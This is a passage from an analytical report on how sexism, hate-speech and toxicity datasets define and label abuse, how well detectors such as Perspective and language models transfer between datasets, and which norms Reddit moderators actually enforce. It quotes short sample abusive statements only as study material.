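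Perspective was worse at detecting sexism in the tweets than a rule that flagged any message with a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress". Perspective gave benevolently sexist tweets lower toxicity scores than the often angry non-sexist tweets from the hostile set. A community that wants to remove politely worded sexism would therefore get little help from a toxicity score.

### Abuse aimed at women

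*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexism as explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, alone or in combination with another identity such as race or religion. This definition excludes sexism against men. The paper's dataset, Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), contains 20,000 comments, and *Explaining Matters* (2025) still used it as a benchmark.

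Half the comments come from Gab, a social network that promotes itself as a haven for free speech, including far-right speech. The rest come from 24 subreddits associated with the "manosphere", a loose group of communities that are often hostile to women or feminism. These communities include incels, who resent women for not sleeping with them; Men Going Their Own Way (MGTOW), who believe that women and feminism have corrupted society; men's rights activists; and pick-up artists.

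Kirk and colleagues combined six ways of selecting comments to avoid relying on slurs alone. Perspective scores helped select 70% of the comments, so a toxicity model partly determined what the sexism dataset contains. Of all the comments, 24% were labelled sexist. Because of how the comments were selected, this figure does not measure how common sexism is on Gab or in the manosphere.

EDOS has three levels of labels. Raters first decided whether a comment was sexist, then assigned it to one of four categories, and finally to one of eleven narrower types:

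- **Threats, plans to harm and incitement** make up 9% of the sexist comments.
- **Derogation**, 47%, covers open insults and demeaning claims, such as that women footballers are slow and clumsy.
- **Animosity**, 34%, covers subtler sexism, including backhanded compliments and most sexist jokes.
- **Prejudiced discussion**, 10%, covers defending discrimination or the mistreatment of women.

Animosity also includes gendered slurs that are not meant as an attack on women, as in "Stop being such a little bitch". Such comments make up 19% of the sexist comments in EDOS. Some gaming communities might tolerate this language between friends, but a model trained on the top-level label learns to flag it along with threats of rape. If a model could distinguish the narrower types of sexism, a community could choose which ones to act on.

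The raters were 19 trained women living in the UK, who followed detailed guidelines. Three labelled each comment, and experts decided whether it was sexist when the three disagreed. Kirk and colleagues chose women because sexism chiefly harms them, and chose trained raters after a trial with crowd workers went badly. On 200 test comments, the crowd's majority vote labelled nearly everything sexist, so it was right for 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others. The trained women's majority vote was right 96% of the time, though the comparison is biased in their favour because they had to pass a screening test on the same comments to be hired.

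The contest ranked 84 teams on the top-level task. Kirk and colleagues scored them by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The best scores were 0.87 for deciding whether a comment was sexist, 0.73 for the four categories and 0.56 for the eleven types. A community that wanted to ban backhanded compliments but allow casual swearing could not have relied on these models.

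The ten best systems for the top-level task all misclassified the same 162 of 4,000 test comments. Kirk and colleagues examined 100 of these errors and blamed the raters for 24 and the systems for 76. The systems missed jokes built on stereotypes, faint praise and rare insults such as "hag". They also wrongly flagged a complaint that women have to entertain men to avoid being attacked, and a matter-of-fact explanation of what MGTOW stands for. A subreddit for debating the manosphere would contain many comments like these.

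Earlier datasets often used the term *misogyny* instead of *sexism*. Kirk and colleagues distinguish misogyny, which they define as outright hatred of women, from sexism, but their review found that researchers use both terms inconsistently. Zeinert and colleagues, for example, define misogyny as a kind of hate speech, yet in practice their definition is about as broad as the EDOS definition of sexism. Parikh and colleagues started from women's own accounts, collected by the Everyday Sexism Project, and arrived at 23 types of sexism, including discrimination related to menstruation and motherhood.

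### Reports of sexism and split votes

The EXIST contests (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), which began in 2021, use the broadest label. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) counts a tweet as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. A woman's tweet saying that a stranger put his hand on her leg in the subway therefore counts as sexist.

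This labelling makes sense for a researcher measuring how often sexism comes up online, but it is a poor basis for moderation. EXIST 2025's *Why EXIST?* page suggests that sexism-detection tools could also raise alarms or automatically remove sexist content. A tool that removed everything with the top-level label would delete victims' complaints along with the abuse.

A second task could prevent this. In it, systems separate *direct* sexism from *reported* sexism, which someone recounts, and from *judgemental* messages, which condemn sexism. In 2025, the best system had an F1 of 0.82 for finding tweets with the broad label, but a macro F1 of only 0.57 for classifying the author's intention, the distinction that moderators most need.

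EXIST also differs from the other datasets in preserving disagreement. Six people labelled each of its 10,034 tweets. The "hard" label is the majority's answer, and the "soft" label is the share of raters who chose each answer. The hard evaluation leaves out tweets that split the raters three to three, while the soft evaluation keeps them and rewards a system for predicting the split.

The best system scored 0.84 at predicting the majority label (the hard evaluation) and 0.67 at predicting how people will divide (the soft evaluation), where 1 is a perfect match. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the soft task seems harder. Plaza and colleagues also included only one tweet per author, which avoids a weakness of Waseem and Hovy's data.

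The organisers handled disagreement less thoroughly for the TikTok videos they added in 2025. Only two students, a man and a woman, labelled each video. A member of the research team settled any differences, but the organisers also released the individual labels.

The 2026 EXIST contest dropped tweets and used 8,294 memes and videos. According to its *Why EXIST?* page, the organisers recorded people's eye movements, heart rate and brain activity as they viewed the material, hoping to capture reactions that a label misses. Moderators will not have such recordings for a new post, and they could not tell from a raised heart rate whether the post was acceptable in their community.

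### Four statements, four definitions

The table applies each definition to four statements. The first is an example from the EDOS guidelines, the joke is from the EDOS test data, the teacher's report is from EXIST, and the statement about men is invented. The other verdicts are inferences from the written definitions, and raters might have decided differently.

| Statement | Waseem and Hovy | Samory and colleagues | EDOS | EXIST |
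|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" | Probably not sexist: the stereotype is not negative | Sexist: stereotype | Sexist: backhanded compliment | Sexist: direct |
| A joke that a "smart car" won't start "when the wife is in the driving seat" | Sexist: negative stereotype | Sexist: stereotype | Sexist: probably animosity | Sexist: direct |
| A teacher's report that a boy "could not believe he'd lost a race against a girl" | Not sexist | Not sexist: the teacher does not share the view | Not sexist: no abuse of women | Sexist: reported |
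| "Men can't be trusted with a baby" | Probably not sexist: men are not a minority | Sexist: stereotype | Not sexist: not aimed at women | Unclear: no category fits |

The definitions agree only on the joke, and the ten best EDOS systems all missed it, so agreement on a definition evidently does not ensure that a model can apply it.

Samory and colleagues include statements about men because many of the questionnaires do, but they stress that they do not endorse talk of "reverse sexism". Their raters disagreed with the questionnaires on 21 of the 764 statements, mostly ones that express benevolent sexism or sexism against men. In EXIST, men appear mainly in a category for messages that deny inequality or present men as victims of oppression. A man's complaint that courts favour mothers might therefore be labelled as sexism against women.

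### What communities do with the same statements

Volunteer moderators often do not need to decide whether a comment is sexist. In r/AskHistorians, the joke about the car would break the rule against jokes, and moderators could remove a demeaning remark under "Be Nice". In r/RoastMe, moderators would probably allow a jibe about a woman's driving unless they considered it "hating" or "bullying". Reddit's site-wide ban on promoting hate plainly covers some of the derogation and incitement in EDOS, but it would be hard to apply to "delicate flowers".

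A support group for women would have the opposite problem with EXIST. Its members may have joined to talk about sexist bosses, relatives or strangers, and a model that perfectly reproduced the top-level labels would flag many of their posts.

Much of what EDOS labels as sexist would be ordinary conversation in the manosphere subreddits. The belief that feminism has corrupted society is a premise of MGTOW, so a moderator there would hardly remove a comment for expressing it. An EDOS rater might well label the same comment as prejudiced discussion, a category that includes "the ideology of male victimhood". A model trained on EDOS learns the vocabulary of these communities' members and the judgments of trained women who saw each comment without its thread or any information about its author. It does not learn the communities' norms, whether or not those norms deserve any deference.

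The same training also doesn't teach the model the rules of communities that oppose sexism, such as whether a forum permits quoting sexist remarks to criticize them or whether a woman may joke about women. Kirk and colleagues caution that any classifier trained on their data will reflect their values and those of their raters, and that people may legitimately disagree about where sexism begins.

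## Do datasets that use the same word measure the same thing?

Researchers disagree about broader labels such as "hate speech", "toxicity" and "abuse", much as they do about sexism. They apply these labels to collections of comments that overlap only partly, and a classifier trained on one collection often does badly on another with the same label.

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) found 492 datasets of hateful communication in 341 papers published up to March 2022. Of these datasets, 138 concerned hate speech, 62 offensiveness, 59 abusiveness and 38 toxicity. An earlier review by Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) described what each of 63 public datasets of abusive language contained and how raters had labelled it. Neither review directly compared the comments labelled in one dataset with those labelled in another.

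### Comparing the comments behind the labels

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, did so for six English datasets. Three have already appeared in this report: Waseem and Hovy's tweets, Davidson's tweets and Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The others are AMI, which contains misogynistic and other tweets; HatEval, which covers hate against women and immigrants; and TRAC, which contains Facebook posts labelled for aggression.

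The method uses *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar ways. Fortuna and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the words in each comment, then averaged the results for all comments with the same label. This made each label a single point, with labels whose comments use similar language lying close together.

| Labels | What the names suggest | Result |
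|---|---|---|
| Davidson "hate speech" and Wikipedia "identity hate" | The same thing | Close |
| Davidson "hate speech" and Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets | The same thing | Further apart |
| Waseem and Hovy "sexism" and AMI "misogyny" | Nearly the same thing | "Sexism" is closer to Wikipedia "toxic" |
| Wikipedia "toxic" and TRAC "aggression" | Two general terms for bad behaviour | Far apart |
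| Wikipedia "toxic" and "severe toxic" | A difference of degree | Far apart |
| Wikipedia "insult" and "obscene" | Different things | Very close |

These distances reflect topic and website as well as definition. Fortuna and colleagues suspect that the Wikipedia labels cluster together partly because no other dataset came from Wikipedia. But some labels are also inconsistent with each other. In the Wikipedia data, 317 comments labeled "obscene" and 301 labeled "insult" lack the "toxic" label, even though obscenity and insults are supposed to be kinds of toxicity.

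Fortuna and colleagues also checked how well Perspective's toxicity score separated the comments under each label from harmless ones. F1 was highest for labels such as "toxic" and "offensive" and lowest for threats and severe toxicity. Much of this difference may be due to how common each label is. In Davidson's data, 83% of tweets are hateful or offensive, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.91. But frequency can't easily explain why Perspective did better on Davidson's hate speech than on HatEval's, since hateful tweets made up only about a quarter of the Davidson test and 42% of HatEval. The two datasets evidently contain different kinds of "hate speech".

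### Training on one dataset, testing on another

A more common way to compare datasets is to train a classifier on dataset A, measure its F1 on comments from A that were held out of training, and then measure it again on dataset B. If the labels differ, the researcher first has to convert them to a common set, for instance by counting both "racist" and "sexist" as "hateful". The drop in F1 shows how much of what the classifier learned was specific to A.

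Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two systems that had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They reproduced both results but found that test data had been used in training each system. The first, by Badjatiya and colleagues, learned its word embeddings from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. For the second, Agrawal and Awekar duplicated hateful tweets to balance the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both.

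| Macro F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, reproduced | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Same dataset, after fixing the error | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Same dataset, tested only on new authors | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Tested on HatEval | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The first two rows use three labels and the last two use only two, hateful or not, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The fall is still large, and on HatEval both systems missed about 87% of the hateful tweets.

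The third row covers how much the most prolific users wrote, a question Waseem and Hovy's paper left open. Among the tweets still available in late 2018, one user had written 44% of the sexist ones and another had written 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that did nothing but recognise these two users would have an F1 of 0.87.

Testing on new authors lowered F1 about as much as testing on a different dataset, even though the definition, raters and website stayed the same. A large drop between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that they define hate differently, because the classifier may have learned the habits of a few authors.

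Arango and colleagues then limited each user to 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. With half as many training examples as before, F1 for hateful tweets in HatEval rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for the first system and 0.62 for the second. These new scores are modest, because flagging every tweet in HatEval as hateful would score 0.59. Macro F1, which also counts the harmless tweets, rose only to 0.52 and 0.54.

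Other researchers found similar drops. Gröndahl and colleagues, cited by Arango and colleagues, tested the first system on two other Twitter datasets with similar labels and got F1 scores of 0.33 and 0.47. They concluded that the data and the labelling criteria matter more than the type of model. Agrawal and Awekar had themselves trained on Twitter posts and tested on Wikipedia comments, with an F1 below 0.10.

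### Who the hate is aimed at

Datasets with similar definitions can still contain hate against different people. Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely cited English datasets and compared the targets at three stages: those named in the definition, those the researchers took steps to collect or label, and those mentioned in the finished data. For the first two stages, they found:

- 3 datasets in which the targets matched exactly
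- 7 whose definitions named targets that the researchers did not then label
- 2 in which the researchers labelled more targets than the definition named
- 3 with no specified targets at either stage, because they were about general abuse or toxicity

The seven are the most worrying for anyone choosing a dataset by its definition. Raters' instructions often listed several groups, but the raters recorded only whether a comment was hateful. This made it hard to tell whether the dataset had many examples of hate against disabled people, for example, or almost none.

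Yu and colleagues searched the hateful comments in the finished datasets for words associated with eleven kinds of target, such as race, religion and political affiliation. In datasets for which researchers had specified targets, each unspecified category accounted for between 1% and 16% of the comments. These percentages are rough, because the word search identified the right target in 21 of the 33 comments checked.

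Keyword matches are good enough to show large differences between datasets. Among the tweets labeled hate speech in the Davidson dataset, 33% matched a word for race and 3% matched a political word. Among the tweets labeled offensive in OLID, 2% matched a word for race and 29% matched a political word. Yu and colleagues warn that a classifier meant to detect hate against women might in practice detect opposition to left-wing politics if the two often occur together in the training data.

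### Testing one ability at a time

*HateCheck* is designed to show which comments a classifier gets wrong, since an overall F1 score does not. It uses *functional tests*, an idea from software engineering, which consist of short, simple cases that each test one ability. Its 3,728 cases are divided into 29 tests, 18 of hateful statements and 11 of harmless ones that resemble them. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reading earlier research and interviewing 21 people at charities and other organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag *counter-speech*, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

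The researchers wrote most cases as templates and filled in seven groups. They tested four models in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of Google's language model BERT, one trained on Davidson's tweets and the other on a larger Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial products, Perspective's "identity attack" score and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of cases each model classified correctly.

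| Test | Example | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statement | "Immigrants are scum" | 91% | 81% | 99% | 10% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Reclaimed slur | A slur used proudly by the speaker | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
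| Neutral mention of a group | "We are a group of women" | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |

SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases only because it flagged so little, and it missed 91% of the hateful ones. The other three models apparently flagged hateful phrases regardless of the words around them. They would have wrongly flagged many comments in an anti-racist forum, where people regularly quote abuse to object to it.

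The BERT model trained on Davidson's data also caught only 35% of template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups. Its macro F1 of 0.71 on held-out tweets did not reveal this gap. The model may have learned to miss these cases from Davidson's raters, who were lenient towards sexist slurs.

*HateCheck* can reveal a weakness, but passing it does not show that a model is good, because its test cases are much simpler than real comments and have no surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful, so the tests don't show how well a model handles r/RoastMe. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages.

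*HateCheck* also has its own definition of hate speech, which is unfair to models trained on a different one. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) therefore adjusted the expected answers to fit six datasets' definitions, and added cases about men, white people and ordinary insults. Models still often failed to follow the definition of the dataset they were trained on. Davidson's definition covers incitement to violence, expressions of hatred and insults to a group, but models trained on Davidson's tweets recognised only the first well. A dataset's definition is evidently not enough to predict what a model trained on it will flag.

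### An ordinary day on Twitter

Tests on selected comments also give little information about how well a detector works on everything people post. To measure that, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, randomly sampled tweets from a single day, September 21, 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained raters labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

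Tonneau and colleagues used *average precision* to evaluate Perspective, publicly available hate speech classifiers and two language models. To calculate it, they ranked the tweets from the highest score to the lowest. For each hateful tweet, they found the percentage of hateful tweets among that tweet and all those ranked above it, then averaged these percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the percentage of hateful tweets in the sample.

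| Test data | Average precision, all models | Perspective, English only |
|---|---|---|
| *HateCheck* cases | 87.2% | 95.1% |
| Existing research datasets | 40% | 58.9% |
| *HateDay* | 9.4% | 10.1% |

Part of this gap is due to different base rates, as with the Wikipedia comments. With the same error rates, the hypothetical model that had 83% precision on the enriched Wikipedia data would have only 21% precision on data where 0.7% of tweets are hateful.

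The comments in ordinary traffic also differ from those in research datasets. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and detectors distinguished them poorly. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in research datasets resembled those in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. Hate based on politics, for example, was especially common on Twitter but rare in the research datasets. The amount of labelled data had no significant effect.

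*HateDay* and *HateCheck* define hate speech differently, although Röttger worked on both. *HateDay* treats "Greens are vermin" as hateful, while *HateCheck* treats "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group. A detector that had learned to ignore political abuse would do well on that *HateCheck* test but miss many of the tweets labelled hateful in *HateDay*, including up to 66% of those in the German sample. Some of the apparent poor performance on real traffic is therefore due to different definitions of hate speech. In Nigeria, a local classifier beat Perspective by 30.9% to 8.6%, and Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this may be because their guidelines and the classifier's drew on the same definition.

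The exact figures also warrant caution because the samples contained few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, and the language models were small ones from 2024. Today's models would probably do better, but hate would still be rare, so even a much better detector would produce many false positives. With the best detectors in the study, catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would have required people to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone.

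### Have large language models solved the problem?

A large language model can classify comments from written instructions, without training on any particular dataset. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues that this does not remove the problem of moving between datasets, citing research that found substantial inconsistencies between the moderation decisions of different language-model systems.

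Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 training examples, and used them to train a fairly small language model called HIPPO. They compared it with copies of the same model that had each learned from only one dataset, and with GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI that had no training on these datasets. The scores are mostly macro F1:

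| Task | HIPPO | Trained on one dataset | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not (OffensEval 2020) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Sexist or not (EDOS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Hateful or not (HatEval) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

GPT-5 mini did nearly as well as the trained models when the label was simply "offensive". It did much worse on HateXplain, where it had to distinguish hateful from offensive as the raters did. A stronger model would probably do better overall, but it would still have to guess where a particular group of raters drew the line. HatEval is an exception, because training on its own examples seems to have hurt performance more than it helped.

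HIPPO beat the individually trained models on 14 of the 17 tasks, so combining datasets with different labels can evidently improve performance. Edman and colleagues also report substantial improvements on unfamiliar kinds of data. Larger models seem to help too. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), performance on datasets not used in training rose with model size. The same paper compared training a whole model with training only a simple classifier on top of it. Training only the classifier, which takes less computation, lowered performance by less than 2 percentage points on the original dataset but by up to 7 on others, a weakness that a conventional test on the original dataset would have largely hidden.

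The problem has therefore shrunk but not disappeared. *PersonaHate* (November 2026), a paper about training detectors on artificial examples, still describes poor transfer between datasets as a common failure. One of its models had an F1 of 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.71 on another.

### Should every dataset use the same definition?

Definitions arguably should differ, since police and online forums use models for different purposes. Berezin and colleagues point out that the law may protect a remark that a platform is entitled to remove, and that one dataset may label it toxic and another non-toxic without anybody being inconsistent. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, similarly argue that learning a single boundary between toxic and non-toxic is an incomplete goal when standards vary between communities.

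The problem with hate speech datasets is undocumented differences in what they cover, and a universal definition would be a poor solution. If one dataset includes political abuse and another excludes it, a moderator can choose between them, but only if the documentation states the difference. If both are labeled only "hate speech", a researcher may merge them, or mistake a disagreement between raters for an error by the model.

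Researchers still merge datasets this way. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets under the labels "hate" and "neutral". Three of them had separated hateful comments from offensive ones, but the paper labels both "hate". It warns readers that this is a simplification. Edman and colleagues mostly kept the original labels, which is better, but their standard yes-or-no prompt asks only whether a text belongs to a category such as "hateful", without specifying whose definition to use.

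Fortuna and colleagues recommend that researchers define categories clearly, avoid inventing new names for old ones, and show how a new category relates to those in existing datasets. They also ask for details of where the comments came from and how they were selected. With language models, researchers can also put the definition in the prompt. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tests this by assembling definitions from separate parts, such as a list of targets or an exception for speech that is merely offensive.

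Moderators cannot rely on the documentation alone, because models' output often doesn't match it. Before adopting a detector, they would do better to run it on a random sample of their own community's comments and read what it flags. In a political forum, an afternoon of this should show whether the detector labels comments calling the Greens vermin as hate speech.

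## What do communities enforce, and how much of it would a toxicity model catch?

Most rules that Reddit communities write have nothing to do with toxicity, but many of the comments their moderators remove are abusive. A toxicity model therefore looks much worse if researchers count the rules it covers than if they count the removals it would have predicted. Neither count shows whether communities agree on which comments are abusive.

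### The rules that subreddits write

To find out what subreddits regulate, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, read the rules of 1,000 subreddits, chosen at random from the 10,000 most active. Just over half, 523, had written rules, with about seven each. The researchers sorted all 3,789 rules into 24 types, allowing a rule to belong to several. The table shows some of the main ones:

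| Rule type | Share of subreddits with rules that have one | Share of all rules |
|---|---|---|
| Format of posts | 45% | 14% |
| Civility | 40% | 6% |
| Staying on topic | 39% | 7% |
| Links and outside content | 37% | 10% |
| Images | 30% | 7% |
| Sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content | 27% | 5% |
| Advertising | 26% | 5% |
| Harassment | 24% | 4% |
| Spam | 24% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 20% | 3% |
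| Revealing personal information | 16% | 3% |
| Trolling | 10% | 2% |

Rules on civility, harassment, hate speech and trolling together make up at most 15% of the total. Some of the other rules are too unusual for any general model to cover, such as the r/otterable subreddit's requirement that every post contain otters.

A subreddit's topic seems to influence its rules more than its size does. Among art subreddits with rules, 85% regulate the format of posts and 56% have a rule on copyright. Political subreddits are the most likely to ban hate speech, at 67%, though the sample included only 17 of them. Moderators mostly write their own rules, since only 3% of rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit.

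Four out of five subreddits with rules had none on hate speech, but Reddit's site-wide policy still applies to them, and moderators may also remove a racist comment under a general rule to be civil. A count of written rules therefore understates how widely communities object to abuse.

Communities outside Reddit also differ in what they regulate. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) examined Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, and likewise found an average of about seven rules per server. "Harassment" and "violent" were among the most common words in the rules. But some servers banned sexual content while others allowed nudity, and some restricted extremist political views that others would tolerate as free speech.

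### What moderators remove

Written rules do not show how often moderators enforce them or what else moderators remove. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied the removed comments themselves. From May 2016 to March 2017, they recorded Reddit comments as people posted them and checked each one again 24 hours later. Reddit replaces a comment's text with "removed" if a moderator takes it down and with "deleted" if its author does, so the researchers could identify moderators' removals even when nobody had explained them.

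They discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove everything below an offending comment. They then kept the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals, which left 2.8 million removed comments.

For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of removed comments and comments the moderators had left up. They then ran each of the 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments. In effect, the r/science classifier predicted what r/science's moderators would have done with a comment from r/nba, a basketball subreddit.

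The researchers used these predictions to look for three kinds of norm:

- **Macro norms** apply almost everywhere. The researchers looked for these in comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove.
- **Meso norms** apply in a group of subreddits whose classifiers tend to remove the same comments. There were six such groups, with between 3 and 43 members.
- **Micro norms** apply in one subreddit that fitted none of the groups. There were four of these: r/AskReddit, r/askscience, r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/creepyPMs.

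To find a group's own norms, the researchers divided the share of classifiers inside the group that would remove a comment by the share outside it that would. Suppose 20 of 22 classifiers in a group would remove a joke, but only 8 of the other 78 would. The shares are 91% and 10%, so the joke scores about 9. The researchers kept the 1% of comments with the highest scores. Software sorted these comments into topics, and three people read ten from each topic to work out which norm the comments broke.

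They identified 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms. The last column of this table is a judgment based on the usual definition of toxicity, and does not come from the study:

| What moderators remove | Where | Would a toxicity model cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Racist and homophobic hate speech | Nearly all 100 subreddits | Yes |
| Personal attacks | Nearly all | Yes |
| Abuse and criticism of moderators | Nearly all | Only the abuse |
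| Pornographic links | Nearly all | No |
| Jokes and sarcasm | A group of 22, including r/AskHistorians and r/science | No |
| Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants | r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool | Yes |
| Comments that only say thanks | Two groups, r/AskReddit and r/askscience | No |
| High-school science theories | r/askscience | No |

Toxicity models fit the macro norms fairly well. Seven of the eight involve slurs, insults or other attacks, at least in the examples given, and the eighth prohibits pornographic links. Only about four of the 21 meso norms clearly concern insults or hostility, and hardly any of the micro norms do. A toxicity model would thus be more useful for enforcing the norms that communities share than those that make a community distinctive.

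Even one of the macro norms depends on the community. Moderators removed heated comments for or against Donald Trump, depending on the subreddit. A toxicity model might flag the insults in these comments, but it could not detect which side a subreddit favoured.

The macro norms are the most convincing part of the study. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) also reports eight macro norms with a lower threshold of 85 classifiers, so their number does not seem to depend on the exact cut-off.

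The meso and micro norms are more doubtful. They include bans on "excessive hedging" in a group of 43 subreddits and on references to history in r/AskReddit, which few moderators would recognise as their policy. These norms were inferred from classifiers' predictions of what moderators would do with comments from other subreddits. The classifiers were not very accurate, with an average F1 of 71.4% on data in which half the comments had been removed by moderators. If that figure is for the removed comments, a program that removed everything would have scored 66.7%. Choosing the comments on which one group's classifiers differed most from the rest also tends to pick out those classifiers' mistakes. The three readers could not identify any norm in 32 of the 100 topics.

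A community may likewise appear to tolerate some comments only because a classifier fails to predict that moderators would remove them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that hostility towards Muslims and immigrants did not violate norms on most of Reddit. Their example is a comment that calls immigrants "rubbish" without using a slur. Many moderators might remove it, but a classifier trained mainly on comments with slurs could easily miss it.

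### How political subreddits keep their own level of toxicity

Records of removals also miss any norm that people follow without enforcement. If nobody posts spoilers in a subreddit, its moderators have none to remove, and a classifier trained on these records cannot learn that the moderators would object. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020) found evidence in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning* that people adjust to a community before anyone corrects them.

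They used Perspective to measure the share of toxic comments in political subreddits from April 2017 to February 2018. Many subreddits kept a steady level for months that differed from the level elsewhere. It was low in r/NeutralPolitics, for example, and high in r/uncensorednews. Since members come and go, something must keep newcomers in line with the existing level. The researchers compared four possible explanations:

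- People who already write that way choose to join.
- Newcomers adjust before their first comment, perhaps by reading the rules or other people's comments.
- Newcomers adjust after they start commenting, as others react to them.
- Those who do not fit in leave.

To measure how much newcomers adjusted before their first comment in a political subreddit, the researchers compared the toxicity of those first comments with that of the newcomers' comments in other political subreddits during the previous month. If 12% of the earlier comments were toxic and 6% of the first comments were, the adjustment would be minus 6 percentage points. The researchers measured the other three effects with similar comparisons.

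Newcomers' adjustment before their first comment explained the most. Their first comments nearly matched the toxicity of the subreddit they were joining, while they kept writing toxic comments at their old rate in other political subreddits. Users similarly changed their language between r/RoastMe and r/ToastMe.

Political subreddits therefore seem to have norms about toxicity, which most newcomers learn without a moderator's help. With the same threshold for every subreddit, Perspective would flag few comments in r/NeutralPolitics and many in r/uncensorednews, including many that members there presumably consider normal. Rajadesingan and colleagues expect communities with different sensibilities to have different scores, and they do not assume that these communities share Perspective's idea of toxicity. The scores do not indicate whether members of r/uncensorednews regard their comments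 as rude but acceptable, or as not rude at all.

### Removals with a stated reason

Chandrasekharan and colleagues had to guess why moderators had removed each comment. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* introduces *NormVio*, a dataset that includes the reason for each removal. To build it, the researchers collected up to 500 recent comments by each moderator of the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers in April 2021. They kept the comments that replied to a removed comment and either gave the number of the broken rule or quoted its text. They then recovered the removed comments from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit.

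This produced 20,137 removed comments from about 3,200 subreddits. For comparison, the researchers added 31,875 comments that moderators had left up, taken from the same discussions as the removed ones. To label the violations, they trained classifiers on the rules that Fiesler and colleagues had sorted by hand, then grouped the results into nine types:

| Type | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Incivility | "Be civil" |
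| Harassment, including revealing personal information | "Don't harass others" |
| Hate speech | "No racism, sexism" |
| Trolling | "No trolls or bots" |
| Spam, including reposts and piracy | "No excessive posting" |
| Format, including images and links | "Use the correct tags" |
| Content, including spoilers and low-quality posts | "No low-quality posts" |
| Off-topic, including unwanted politics | "Only relevant posts" |
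| Meta-rules, such as those on voting | "No Downvoting" |

Incivility and hate speech accounted for only 55% of the removed comments, and most of these were uncivil rather than hateful. The paper uses this figure to argue that researchers have concentrated on too narrow a range of violations. But 55% is a low estimate of the share a toxicity model should cover, because it leaves out harassment and trolling. It is also imprecise, because the classifiers that sorted the comments by type sometimes made mistakes.

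The researchers then tested how well different models could detect each type of violation. For Perspective, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each type. Perspective missed 42% of all violations, and a model trained only on *NormVio*'s incivility and hate speech removals missed 34%.

The second result is better than it may seem, because about 45% of the violations were of types the specialised model was not trained to detect. Even if it caught every case of incivility and hate speech, it must also have caught about a quarter of the other violations. Many comments that moderators remove as trolling or harassment are presumably also rude, and some off-topic comments may be too.

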